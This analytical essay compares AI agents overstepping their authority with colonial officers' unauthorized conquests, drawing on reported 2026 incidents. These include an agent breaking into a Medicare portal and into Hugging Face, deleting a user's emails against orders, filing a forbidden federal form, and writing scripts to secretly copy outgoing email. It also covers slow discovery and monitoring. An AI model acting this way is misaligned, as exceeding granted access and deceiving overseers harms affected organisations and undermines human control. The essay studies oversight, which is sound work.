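Anderson thinks unauthorized conquest is likely only when an agent both knows more than his principal and wants something different. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) states that differing aims are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. Anderson would agree that they are not sufficient, but he treats them as necessary. They are plausibly unnecessary for AI agents, which can do damage while pursuing exactly the task they were given.

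The Australian case looks like this. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". The agent's actions, as reported, can be explained without assuming it had any purpose beyond answering the question.

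Researchers disagree about whether agents have such purposes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda". A month earlier, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cited recent evidence that agents acquire goals such as survival and will deceive people. In 2025, Kolt called the evidence of self-interest limited but growing, though none of this evidence shows that an AI agent wants promotion or glory.

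Excessive zeal does not explain every case either. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected the behavior was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but was not certain.

If AI agents have no private interests, many of the traditional methods for controlling agents will not work on them. Hill could calculate what dismissal would cost a colonial governor because the governor wanted his salary. Kolt notes that an AI program could be made to care about its own resources, but this might create the conflict of interest that penalties were meant to prevent. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a mixed chain, in which a client steers a human adviser through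 pay and a written specification governs the adviser's AI system.

AI companies do have private interests. Kolt observes that profit-making corporations build the most advanced agents, so these agents may serve someone other than the user. In this respect, the closest counterpart to Rhodes or Goldie is an AI company, which answers to investors while governments try to supervise it.

### Vague orders and lost ones

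Kolt illustrates a vague instruction with a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying the site, goods or methods. Under the law, a human agent should interpret such an order reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Hicks Beach's letters to Frere were similarly vague.

But some AI agents have exceeded clear orders. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting them, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the instruction to wait dropped out of the model's working memory because the inbox was so large. If so, the agent lost the order after receiving it, which rarely happened to officers who carried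 written orders.

When asked later, the agent said that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That answer is weak evidence, much like Peters's 1917 account of what Berlin had wanted in 1884. A log could show whether the rule was still in the model's context when it acted. Historians would similarly like to know whether Bonnier had received his orders when he acted, since they may have been sent after he sailed.

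Other cases look more like plain disobedience. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, the developer Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its agents had submitted a federal form after being told not to.

SmarterArticles also reports a study by Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs. The similarity to Anderson's 22 per cent is a coincidence, because the study counted attempts and Anderson counted only successes.

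### Rewards for results

Developers often train a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends only on finishing the task, training can favour overreach whether or not the model has ambitions, so the comparison does not depend on showing that AI agents have them. Training changes the model directly, whereas Joffre's promotion could lead a captain in the Sudan to overreach only if he heard of it, hoped for the same and decided to take the risk.

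GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to this idea. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But it had not met the standard for staying within its authority. The British government had faced much the same trade-off when it appointed Frere.

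A developer has a better chance than the Colonial Office had of separating persistence from disobedience, because it can retrain the model and test it again. OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, to see whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in no cases.

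That is a large change, but a developer's own test, written after one incident, provides little evidence about other situations. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Developers can change an agent's tendencies but cannot yet be sure that each change will be an improvement.

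### How long discovery took

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
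| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Early reports dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Counting from then to 10 September in Australia gives 84 days but mixes two time zones.

In 1899 it took 64 days for Peteau's letter to travel from the Niger and for the French cabinet to act on it. OpenAI took almost as long to find an event in its own records. It started looking only after the Hugging Face break-in, and the search was slow because it covered "billions" of runs. The company then took another 29 days to tell the Australians. Some of the later delay was on the Australian side, because the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

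Such delays appear to be common. On Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and its list can include only incidents that somebody made public.

Agents also work faster than armies. For Frere, getting an answer from London took about 1.3 times as long as the 31 days he gave the Zulus. The Medicare timeline puts the break-in at around four to five in the morning. If the break-in took an hour, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it were about 1,300 times as long. Relative to how fast each acted, the agent was much further from its principal than Frere was from his.

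An AI agent's unauthorized actions can be discovered far sooner than a frontier officer's. On 20 September a monitoring system flagged an OpenAI agent that had reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be working offline. According to Mint, the alert came after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Anderson found that unauthorized acquisitions were rarer where there was a telegraph, but the telegraph helped only if the capital was paying attention, and logs evidently help only if someone is paying attention to them.

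### Keeping the gains

On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Colonial governments, by contrast, often kept officers in service after they had exceeded their authority. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, so it is weak evidence of what developers usually do.

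OpenAI found the fault in tests, before any public release, so its decision was more like declining to appoint an officer than refusing a conquest he had already made. Empires often had few other candidates for a post, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing that month.

Developers may also feel less pressure to accept what an agent has already done when it happens in testing. When agents break into another company's systems to look for answers to an evaluation, their score no longer measures their ability, so the developer has little reason to keep the result. The Medicare files were of modest value too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

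The temptation is probably stronger in ordinary commercial use. A customer whose agent has finished a difficult job may not ask how it did it, and a developer whose customers are pleased has little reason to investigate. By accepting the work, they would in effect ratify how it was done, perhaps without knowing it. The commitment problem should be milder for developers than it was for ministers, since a developer can retrain a model without convincing it that a threat is serious.

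Outsiders can make it harder for a government or company to accept overreach, as Britain did for Bismarck. The Medicare incident strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. One of Reuters' sources said the Hugging Face incident had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. The people whose systems an agent enters are therefore better placed to apply such pressure than most African rulers were, because some of them can pass laws or stop buying the models.

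### Predictions that could be tested

If the colonial pattern carries over, developers are likely to tolerate overreach most when it succeeds and does little harm to outsiders. They could tolerate it by keeping the result, scoring the run as a success or leaving the agent in service unchanged. The comparison would fail on this point if developers treated successful and unsuccessful overreach alike.

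Public incidents are a poor sample for testing whether developers tolerate overreach more often when it succeeds, because they leave out cases where an agent exceeded its authority and everyone was pleased with the result. Anderson's list has the opposite gap, since it leaves out the conquests that governments refused. Manifold's list of 59 incidents is also too small. If developers tolerated 60 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures, a study would need about 97 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

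An experiment would be better, because historians cannot vary the outcome of a past event such as the attack on Goubanko. Researchers could give a developer's reviewers the same log of an agent exceeding its instructions and randomly vary only whether the task succeeded and whether an outsider complained.

A developer could test the effect of rewards in a similar way. It could train two copies of one model, scoring one only on results and the other also on staying within its instructions, and then give both some tasks that they could not complete without exceeding their instructions. If both copies exceeded their instructions equally often, the parallel with officers' promotions would be much weaker.

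A minister who heard of a campaign halfway through had more reason to stop it than one who heard after the victory. The comparison therefore also predicts that developers will be more willing to halt an agent in the middle of an unauthorized act than to discard its finished work. OpenAI's response on 20 September fits this prediction, but the company might have discarded a finished run as well. Developers may already have the records to test the prediction, because alerts reach them at different stages of a run, partly by chance. Outsiders could not test it from the published disclosures, most of which do not even name the exact model.
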